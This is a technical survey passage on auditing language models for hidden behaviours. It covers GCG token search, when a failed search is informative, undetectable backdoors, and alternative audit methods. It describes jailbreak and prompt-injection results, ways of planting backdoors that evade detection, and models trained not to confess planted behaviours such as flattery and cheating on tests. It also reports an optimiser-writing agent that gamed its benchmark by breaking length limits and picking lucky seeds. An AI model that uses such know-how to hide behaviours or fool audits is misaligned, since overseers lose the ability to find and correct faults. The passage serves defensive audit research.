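
An auditor can occasionally prove that a search was bound to fail. The counting argument for short prompts shows that two-token prompts can produce at most about 1 in 50,000 of the three-token strings that can be made from GPT-2's vocabulary. But the argument doesn't show which strings are unreachable, and it excludes nothing once the prompt is as long as the output. Jones and colleagues used prompts of up to eight tokens.

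For a single token, an exact test can show that no prompt will make the model output it under greedy decoding. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final activations by a list of numbers stored for that token, and greedy decoding picks the token with the highest score. Suppose each list held one number, and three tokens had −1, 0.5 and 2. The third token scores highest when the activation is positive and the first when it is negative, so the second is never picked, whatever the prompt. Real lists are longer, but the same thing can happen because a vocabulary has many more tokens than each list has numbers.

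Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 public models for impossible tokens, which no activations can make the model's top prediction. They first ran a quick search for activations that would put a given token on top. Finding none within a fixed number of steps didn't prove that the token was impossible, so they then ran a slower method that either finds suitable activations or proves that there are none. Thirteen models, all of them translation models, had impossible tokens, and nearly all of these tokens were rare or meaningless. None of the seven language models had any.

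A token that fails the test is out of reach, but one that passes could be too, because prompts may never produce the activations it needs. Auditors have no comparable test for a whole reply. Jiang and Haghtalab got GPT-2's last layer to produce a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, but they chose the input vectors freely instead of using tokens, so there may be no prompt that produces it.

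### How much depends on the optimiser

By tuning GCG, Straznickas and colleagues cut the average time needed to force a string in the 2023 trojan contest from 120 seconds to 17 on a single A100 GPU. The contest's track for eliciting harmful replies allowed about 69 seconds per prompt. With that limit, an auditor using the default settings would have given up on many strings that the tuned version forces. Straznickas and colleagues warn that researchers proposing rival methods often run GCG with poor settings or count the computation unfairly. In one comparison, both methods took 10 to 15 minutes, but GCG ran on one GPU while its rival made many calls to GPT-4.

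A small budget can complicate a finding about models, as a later test shows. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three open models and judged the replies in two ways. One check counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. The other asked GPT-4o whether the reply was harmful.

| Model | Harmful requests, no refusal phrase | Harmful requests, GPT-4o's verdict | Coding requests, GPT-4o's verdict |
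|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% | 63.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | – | 4.0% | 12.3% |

Success fell as the models got larger, and for Qwen the choice of judge alone made a difference of 31 percentage points. The phrase check didn't work on GPT-OSS-20B, which rarely uses those phrases in its written reasoning. Tan and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but the three models come from different developers, so size isn't the only thing that varies. Tan and colleagues also suggest that the larger models' loss is harder to optimise. If so, the 4% reflects GCG's limitations and not a shortage of working prompts. The searches were also small, with 20,000 evaluations (200 rounds of 100 candidates) compared with 256,000 in Zou and colleagues' settings.

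*Claudini* (2026) describes AI agents that received the code and results of more than 30 earlier optimisers and wrote new ones. With equal computation, the best of these beat all the earlier methods, including versions tuned by a conventional program. On a 20-billion-parameter safety classifier, the highest success rate rose from 48% to 80%. The agents mostly recombined known ideas, so the earlier methods had left much room for improvement. An auditor who relied on the best earlier optimiser would have overestimated how well the classifier resists attack.

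One test in *Claudini* shows searches failing because of the optimiser. The task was to find a prompt that made a model produce a string of ten random tokens, and the prompt could have 15 tokens. The experimenters knew this was possible, because an instruction to repeat the string would fit. The search also optimised exactly what they wanted, the probability of the string. Yet on a model from the Qwen family, the strongest earlier optimiser ended with an average loss of 4.02 on new targets, or 2.45 after tuning. One agent started the search with the target already in the prompt and reached a loss of 0.04. The experimenters set this shortcut aside because they wanted better optimisers, but it confirms that the other searches had missed good prompts.

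### Misleading gradients and misleading objectives

GCG tests only the swaps that its gradient estimate shortlists, so a poor estimate can keep it from ever trying good ones. Cardoso and colleagues measured this in searches for prompts that activate chosen features of Gemma 2 2B. They took prompts from earlier GCG runs, tried new swaps and checked how the gradient ranked the ones that helped. Among the shortlisted tokens, the helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranking, although the largest gains came disproportionately from the top. When they drew swaps from the model's own predictions instead, some of the helpful ones used tokens that the gradient ranked among the worst, which GCG would not have tried. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

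Chance also plays a large part. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same prompt, the final activations typically differed by a fifth of the highest activation found in a large text collection. Searches that started from text the model had written beat those that started from random tokens in 62% of cases. One failed run is therefore weak evidence even about what GCG can do. *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that AutoPrompt and GCG make up for inaccurate gradient estimates by testing large batches, so a failure may be less informative if the search used small batches.

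Some training methods make gradients less useful without removing the inputs that cause failures. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine published defences against adversarial inputs and found that seven relied on this effect. According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a strong sign of this effect is that attacks without access to the model's internals succeed where gradient-based attacks fail. An auditor can check for this by running a gradient-free search alongside GCG.

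The final loss helps the auditor tell a weak optimiser from a bad objective. If the loss is still high, the search never met the objective, and a better optimiser might. If the loss is low but the behaviour hasn't appeared, more optimisation of the same objective is unlikely to help. The auditor can check this with little compute by writing the target opening into the model's reply, as Zhu and colleagues did. Changing the objective can then change the audit's conclusion, as it did for the model protected by circuit breakers.

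### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious developer might also hide a behaviour so well that no feasible search would reveal it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, so that a customer who changes a few digits of an application in the right way always gets the loan.

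One published method of planting a backdoor in a classifier uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The classifier behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an auditor who can only submit queries cannot feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Gradients would probably not help a search much either, since a nearly correct signature is no more valid than a random one.

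A second construction withstands auditors who have the weights and the training data. The company runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data but tampers with the random numbers the algorithm uses. An auditor could distinguish the resulting classifier from an honestly trained one only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for two simple kinds of classifier, one that uses random transformations of the input (random Fourier features) and a network with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) points out that these proofs cover specific algorithms rather than deep learning in general, and proposes further constructions, including one for language models.

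How the backdoor gets into the model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can only add mislabelled examples to the training data, the usual method in research on language models. These attackers rely on training to produce a model that recognises the trigger. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and get an equally good recogniser. Attackers can't use this method to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

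Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, the secret rule depended on a single number in a list of 16. Attackers planted it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders recovered it with 85% to 93%. In another, the rule depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and both sides did no better than chance on new lists, although the attackers' models had memorised most of their training examples.

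Kaneko's proof gives little help to an auditor whose search has failed, because it assumes the defender starts with examples of the trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly. Kaneko cites work by Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic operations into a transformer's weights. An auditor who suspects this kind of tampering can't rule it out by searching longer. A fault that arose by accident in training hasn't been deliberately hidden, so the ordinary weaknesses of the search are the more likely explanation for failing to find it.

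### Measuring what the search would have caught

To interpret a failed search, the auditor needs to know how often the same search succeeds when the behaviour is present. The auditor can estimate this by planting behaviours like the suspected one in copies of the model, then searching each copy with the same optimiser, objective, prompt length, number of restarts and computing budget as in the real audit. The report should give the share of planted behaviours that the search found.

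The planted behaviours should range from easy to hard, because a single average can hide a sharp drop in success as they get harder. Another of Kaneko's experiments shows such a drop. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the input. A search that was given the planted reply suggested possible strings, which Kaneko used to write test inputs. Kaneko then labelled each input by whether the model gave that reply and trained a defender on the results. With one or two strings, the defender learned the rule from as few examples as a defender trained on the true labels. With three to eight strings, it needed roughly three times as many. With nine strings, some of the five runs failed, and with ten, most did. Finding nothing in a suspect model with this method would therefore be good evidence against a two-string trigger but poor evidence against a ten-string one.

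The measure of difficulty shouldn't depend on the optimiser under test. Cardoso and colleagues graded features by how slowly GCG activated them, which suited their aim of finding where GCG performs poorly. In an audit, that measure would miss behaviours that are hard for other reasons. The length of the trigger, or the number of conditions it combines, would be a better measure.

Whoever tunes the search also shouldn't have access to the planted behaviours used for the final measurement. In *Claudini*, conventional tuning kept lowering the loss on the tuning targets after it had stopped helping on new ones. After one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to exceed the prompt length limit and pick lucky random seeds.

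An auditor can check whether a search stopped too soon by plotting the share of planted behaviours recovered against the number of model runs. Suppose the search recovers 20% of the behaviours with 50,000 runs, 35% with 100,000 and 50% with 200,000. Recovery is still rising, so a failure at 200,000 runs may only mean that the search was too short. If the figures were 60%, 69% and 70%, more runs would add little, but a different optimiser might still find the remaining 30%.

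### How far should a failure lower suspicion?

Once the auditor has a detection rate, Bayes' rule turns a failed search into a probability. Let *p* be the probability, before the search, that the model has the behaviour, and *d* the chance that the search finds it if it is there. If the search never raises a false alarm,

$$P(\text{behaviour} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)} .$$

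If 20 of 100 models like the one under audit have the behaviour, a search with a detection rate of 70% finds it in 14 and misses it in 6. The search also finds nothing in the 80 models without the behaviour. Of the 86 models with an empty result, 6 have the behaviour, so an empty result lowers the probability that the audited model has it from 20% to about 7%. With a detection rate of 10%, the search misses 18 of the 20, and the probability falls only to 18 in 98, or about 18%.

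The detection rate is uncertain. If the auditor planted ten behaviours and recovered seven, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, which puts the probability that the model has the behaviour after a failed search between about 14% and 2%. False alarms also make a failed search less informative. A search that forces a chosen string may succeed on models that have no special tendency to produce it. If it succeeded on 70% of the models without the behaviour, the same as its detection rate, a failure would leave the probability unchanged at 20%.

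Search planners have used the same reasoning at sea. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two years of searching failed to find the wreck. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they represented the possible locations by 75,000 points, each with a probability *w<sub>n</sub>*. For every unsuccessful search they estimated the chance *d<sub>n</sub>* that it would have detected a wreck at that point, and updated the probabilities:

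$$\tilde{w}_n = \frac{(1-d_n)\,w_n}{\sum_{k}(1-d_k)\,w_k} .$$

Points that a search had covered well became less likely locations for the wreck, but were not ruled out. The next search used the resulting map and found the wreck within a week.

Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, observed that an earlier search, which listened for the flight recorders' beacons, had apparently covered the crash site. The beacons had failed. Welsh argued that the planners would never have found the wreck if they had assumed it couldn't be in an area already searched. Stone (2014), in *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper*, replied that after the listening search the calculation should allow both for the possibility that the beacons weren't working and for the possibility that they were working but the searchers had missed them.

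Repeating a token search doesn't help when its objective can't detect the behaviour. Suppose the objective can't detect the behaviour in 5 of the 20 models that have it, and the search succeeds in 14 of the other 15. The detection rate is still 70%, and the probability that a model has the behaviour after one failed search is still 7%. But the objective can't detect 5 of the 6 missed cases, so a second search with the same objective lowers the probability only to about 6%, and no number of further repeats would bring it below 5.9%. A second search with a different objective that had a 70% chance of catching each of the 6 missed cases would lower it to about 2%.

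## How does token search compare with other ways of auditing?

A token search needs white-box access and a score, usually the probability of a target string, and the prompt it returns is often unreadable. Other methods have a language model write the prompts or change how the audited model chooses its words, and several need only a plain-English description of the behaviour. The methods miss different things, so an auditor whose token search has found nothing may learn more from one of the others than from a longer search.

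### Training a model to write prompts

GCG starts afresh for every target string. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, moved that work into training. Their investigator models read a target string and write a prompt intended to make the audited model produce it. Once trained, an investigator can do this for new strings without another search. The training has three stages:

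1. Collect ordinary prompts and the audited model's replies, and train the investigator on the pairs in reverse, so that it predicts the prompt from the reply.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each target string, check which ones make the string more probable, and train the investigator to prefer those.
3. Repeat the second stage several times, penalising prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written.

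The penalty is there because the second stage tended to collapse. Some investigators learned to write "repeat after me" followed by the target string. The audited model complied, so the prompt scored well, but the auditor learned only that the model can repeat a sentence. With the penalty, the score of a prompt *x* for a string *y* in round *i* is

$$r_i(x, y) = \log p(y \mid x) - \lambda \log q_{i-1}(x \mid y),$$

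where *p* is the audited model's probability and *q*<sub>*i*−1</sub> is the average probability that the earlier investigators would write *x*. Suppose λ is 0.5. A "repeat after me" prompt might give the string a log-probability of −1 and have a log-probability of −10 under the earlier investigators, for a score of −1 + 5 = 4. A less obvious prompt with −4 and −40 scores −4 + 20 = 16, so the next investigator learns to prefer it.

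For passages of web text, later rounds found other approaches, such as listing relevant facts or writing an opening that leads naturally into the passage. For harmful strings, the prompts changed only superficially. The examples that Li and colleagues print from all four rounds contain the target string and tell the model to repeat it, in increasingly odd wording. An auditor could prevent this by forbidding prompts that share tokens with the target, as Jones and colleagues did with ARCA.

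The investigators' best-known result is a 100% success rate against Llama-3.1 8B on 50 harmful requests from AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The investigator that scored 100% hadn't gone through the diversity training, and the full version scored 98%. Li and colleagues list 56% for GCG, but they warn that the figures aren't directly comparable because the GCG figure comes from Llama 2 and a different selection of requests. They also say their judge sometimes counts harmless replies as harmful.

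Part of an investigator's skill may come from text written by people. The first stage of its training used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots that may include jailbreaks written by users. When Li and colleagues replaced WildChat with machine-written conversations, the investigator still jailbroke Llama-3.1 8B every time, but its success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it hadn't trained against, fell from 26% to 0%.

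Investigators can also work from a description of the reply they are meant to elicit. For hallucinations, this was a reply that supported a particular misconception, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. Training an investigator directly on a judge's verdict did not improve on the first stage. Li and colleagues therefore had one model write a reply that fits the description and another write a prompt to produce that reply.

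The reported hallucination rate of 85% means that at least one of 25 prompts worked for 85% of the 3,600 descriptions. If every prompt had the same independent chance of working, a chance of about 7% would produce that figure. Investigators that had completed only the first stage already reached 82%, so most of the result comes from asking 25 varied questions rather than from optimisation. Some successes are also doubtful. In one, the prompt is a first-person account of a vampire bite, and Llama continues the story by describing the transformation, which counted as support for the claim that vampire bites turn people into vampires.

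### Looking for a behaviour that nobody has described

An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model has neither a target string nor a description. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a test for this situation in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a hidden preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents about the model, then trained the model not to confess using one of two methods, which produced 56 models in total.

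Sheshadri and colleagues compared 13 sets of tools for finding behaviours planted in language models. None of the sets included a token optimiser. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeded if a judge matched any guess to the planted behaviour. All 13 sets let the agent chat with the model. The additional tools included steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and ways of sampling text outside the usual chat format.

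With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools used an auxiliary language model to write up to 100 varied inputs at a time, and returned the audited model's outputs to the agent:

| What the auxiliary model's inputs made the audited model do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continue raw text with no chat formatting | 58.0% |
| Write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Continue a reply from a given opening | 51.6% |

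When the agent had to write these inputs itself, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone. In two-thirds of the runs where the raw-text tool was available, the agent never used it.

One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The agent rarely identified it with chat alone. When the audited model wrote the user's messages, it made up users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs for one model and 15 of 16 for another, out of four models with this behaviour. Like the trigger scanners, this tool relies on what a model retains from its training.

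The best tools helped most with models that had learned the planted behaviour from documents. For models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

More evidence didn't always help the agent. On a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on those, which cut its success rate to 22.3%. An agent would probably have even more trouble with a gibberish prompt from GCG, and it would first have to guess the behaviour to write GCG's objective.

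The benchmark provides no direct evidence about token search. Its 14 behaviours don't favour the method, because they all appear in response to ordinary conversation or a situation that can be described, and none depends on a secret string.

### Changing the replies instead of the prompts

Skapars and Manino start from a one-sentence description of the behaviour. They build on BLOOM, a program in which an auditor model invents scenarios, plays the user and rates each conversation from 0 to 10 for the behaviour. Their extension, WILT, has the auditor model revise its strategy after seeing which conversations scored well. It also tilts the audited model's choice of words. For each token *v* of a reply, the program runs the model normally and again with an instruction to show the behaviour, then combines the results:

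$$z(v) = \log p(v \mid \text{conversation}) + \beta \log p(v \mid \text{conversation and instruction}).$$

One of the behaviours in the tests is an unprompted fixation on goblins, a quirk that ChatGPT once had. Suppose a model is explaining how bread browns, and the next word can only be "caramel", with a probability of 98%, or "goblins", with 2%. An instruction to mention goblins changes the probabilities to 10% and 90%. If β is 1, the program multiplies each word's two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 100%, so "goblins" rises from 2% to about 16%. This favours words that are plausible both with and without the instruction. The program also removes words whose probability without the instruction is below a cut-off.

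WILT produced a higher average rating than taking the best of several ordinary BLOOM conversations in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. Qwen3.5-4B seemed more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, including dangerous medical advice, when tested with BLOOM, but the two were equally unsafe when tested with WILT.

Skapars and Manino also put two token searches into the same program, BEAST and Thompson and Sklar's FLRT. These are the results for encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, with ratings converted to percentages. All methods had the same computing budget except the single BLOOM conversation, which used less:

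| Method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| BLOOM, one conversation per scenario | 23.5% |
| BEAST, adding tokens to the user's messages | 31.7% |
| FLRT, adding tokens to the user's messages | 33.5% |
| BLOOM, best of eight conversations | 51.0% |
| Revising the auditor's strategy | 66.2% |
| Tilting the replies | 99.5% |
| WILT (both) | 100.0% |

The two token searches did worse than holding the conversation eight times. But both searches ran without gradients, and FLRT used a model with an unsafe instruction in place of its usual fine-tuned reference, so the result doesn't show how GCG would have done.

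A tilted reply isn't one the model gave under normal conditions, so a rating of 100% doesn't mean that users would always see the behaviour. To measure how far tilted replies were from normal ones, Skapars and Manino counted how many ordinary replies to the same message it took to find one that scored as well as a tilted reply. The number ranged from 11 to 898 across six combinations of model and behaviour. The method also depends on the model following the instruction. Gemma-4-E4B sometimes refused to encourage self-harm even when told to, and no method raised its average rating above 50%.

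A related method doesn't need a description, but it needs an earlier version of the model. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates whatever a round of training changed. If *z* is a token's logit, the amplified logit is

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}}).$$

If training made one word ten times more likely relative to another, an α of 0.3 raises that to about twenty times, and the effect builds up over a whole reply. In one test, a small Llama model trained on medical advice that was 5% bad gave harmful answers to a question about marriage once in 10,000 samples. Amplification raised the rate to one in 30. Goodfire also amplified a model after the first 5% of a training run. At that point the model refused a certain request in all 50,000 samples, but the amplified version complied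 once in 25. The fully trained model later complied once in 100.

Amplification also exposed a planted hostile phrase without the trigger, raising its frequency on ordinary prompts from one in 5,000 to one in 50. The auditor could then see what the behaviour was, but not which input caused it. This worked because the planting was imperfect. A model that kept the behaviour fully hidden would never produce the phrase without the trigger. Goodfire cautions that amplified replies overstate how common a behaviour is. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes a similar technique called adversarial decoding.

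Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) argues for comparing models because tests written by people cover only the risks they have already thought of. Target strings and descriptions have the same limitation. An auditor who amplifies the difference between two versions of a model can produce unexpected replies without using either, though someone still has to recognise which replies are bad.

### Conversations and agents

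Some behaviour appears only after several exchanges. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, compared tests written in advance, investigators trained on past conversations, and investigators that keep learning from the audited model's replies. The tasks were to make a model abandon a correct answer, forget a preference the user had mentioned, or produce a harmful string.

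The investigators that kept learning succeeded in 45%, 19% and 77% of cases respectively, averaged over five models. For each model, the average uses the better of two versions of the investigator, one that writes a single message and one that writes two. These investigators needed a few thousand queries per task. Investigators trained on past conversations needed ten to a hundred times as much data, though the same data can be used for many tasks.

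An existing set of written tests almost never made the four newer models abandon a correct answer. But written tests for forgotten preferences succeeded in 35% to 40% of cases on the three smallest models, a higher rate than any investigator achieved. Adding messages didn't always help. On Qwen3-14B, investigators that wrote one message obtained the harmful string in 96% of cases, compared with 30% for those that wrote two.

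These investigators also tended to settle on a single approach. One learned to begin by accusing the model of having just said something wrong, which worked 51.6% of the time. Such a pattern suggests a systematic weakness, but an auditor who stops there may miss other weaknesses. Huang and colleagues got different patterns by training separate investigators on different examples.

GCG is hard to use in a conversation because swapping a token in an early message can change the model's reply and everything after it. The program then has to generate the conversation again before it can compute the loss. Agents present a similar difficulty because their later steps depend on what their tools return.

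*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested whether text hidden in material that an agent reads could make it take an unauthorised action. Against an agent based on Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded in 24.1% of cases, compared with 45.2% for TAP, in which a language model writes and revises the text. GCG also took longer, and random swaps worked about as well as its gradient-guided ones.

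TAP's advantage depended on which model wrote the texts. Its rate was 45.2% with GPT-5 but 10.7% with the smaller GPT-5-mini, less than half of GCG's rate. The writing models also sometimes refused to help or wrote a text that warned the agent not to trust it.

### What each method needs and misses

| Method | Access to the audited model | What the auditor supplies | What it returns | What it tends to miss |
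|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token search | Weights and gradients | A target string or another score | A prompt, often unreadable | Behaviour that takes a long reply or conversation |
| Investigator model | Replies, and the target string's probability | A string or a description | Readable prompts | Inputs unlike its training data |
| Agent with chat tools | Queries | No description | Guesses about the behaviour | Behaviour that needs a very unusual input |
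| BLOOM-WILT | Probabilities of the next token | A description | Conversations with tilted replies | Scenarios the auditor model doesn't think of |
| Model diff amplification | Logits before and after training | An earlier version and some prompts | Exaggerated replies | The triggering input, and faults the earlier version already had |

The best argument for token search is that it can reach inputs no language model would write, such as a meaningless password. However, the token searches that Graham and colleagues ran rarely found such passwords.

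Token search does better than a writer when the score rises gradually and depends on something the writer can't observe. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of each internal feature and examples of text that activated it, then asked for a prompt that would activate it strongly. Counting only text within the accepted range of fluency, evolutionary prompt optimisation got a higher activation than GPT-4o on 97% of features, and GCG did so on 82%. GPT-4o did best at editing a story to make a given word more likely, a task where the goal was clear from the text.

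A token search also needs no helper model, so it isn't limited by a helper's refusals or narrow range of outputs. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) used GCG alongside handwritten prompts to check whether a system prompt could bring back dangerous advice in models whose training was meant to prevent it. The search found such prompts for Gemma and OLMo models, but for Qwen models it found only explicit requests for bad advice, which the handwritten prompts already included.

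The evidence favours prompts written by language models when the aim is to make a model do something recognisable in response to readable text. Hofer and colleagues compared such prompts with GCG on the same agent and tasks, and Sharma and colleagues did the same with hallucinations. In both studies, the model-written prompts mostly did better.

### Combining the methods

An auditor can use a language model to give a token search better starting points. In one version of evolutionary prompt optimisation, Graham and colleagues show GPT-4o the best prompts every 50 rounds and ask it for new ones, which the search then refines. This version reached a higher activation than the ordinary version on 57% of features and a lower activation on 38%. GPT-4o can change several words at once, which single-token swaps can't do.

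An investigator could supply the starting prompts instead. The auditor would have it write 20, keep the few that make the behaviour most probable, and run GCG from each. The auditor also needs to test the starting prompts without refinement. If one produces the behaviour in 3 of 50 new replies and its refined version does so in 30, the search made the prompt much more effective. If the starting prompt already produced it in 28, the auditor should report that prompt, which is easier to read and closer to what a user might send.

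Methods that change the replies could also provide the target string that a token search lacks. For example, amplifying the effect of fine-tuning might reveal an unwanted sentence that nobody had predicted, and GCG could then look for a prompt that makes the ordinary, unamplified model produce it. A tilted reply might be a better target, because the tilt favours words that are already fairly probable under the model, and Zhu and colleagues choose openings partly for this property. There appears to be no published test of either combination. If someone had planted the behaviour, the search would probably still find a prompt other than the trigger that produces it, as happened in the 2023 trojan contest.
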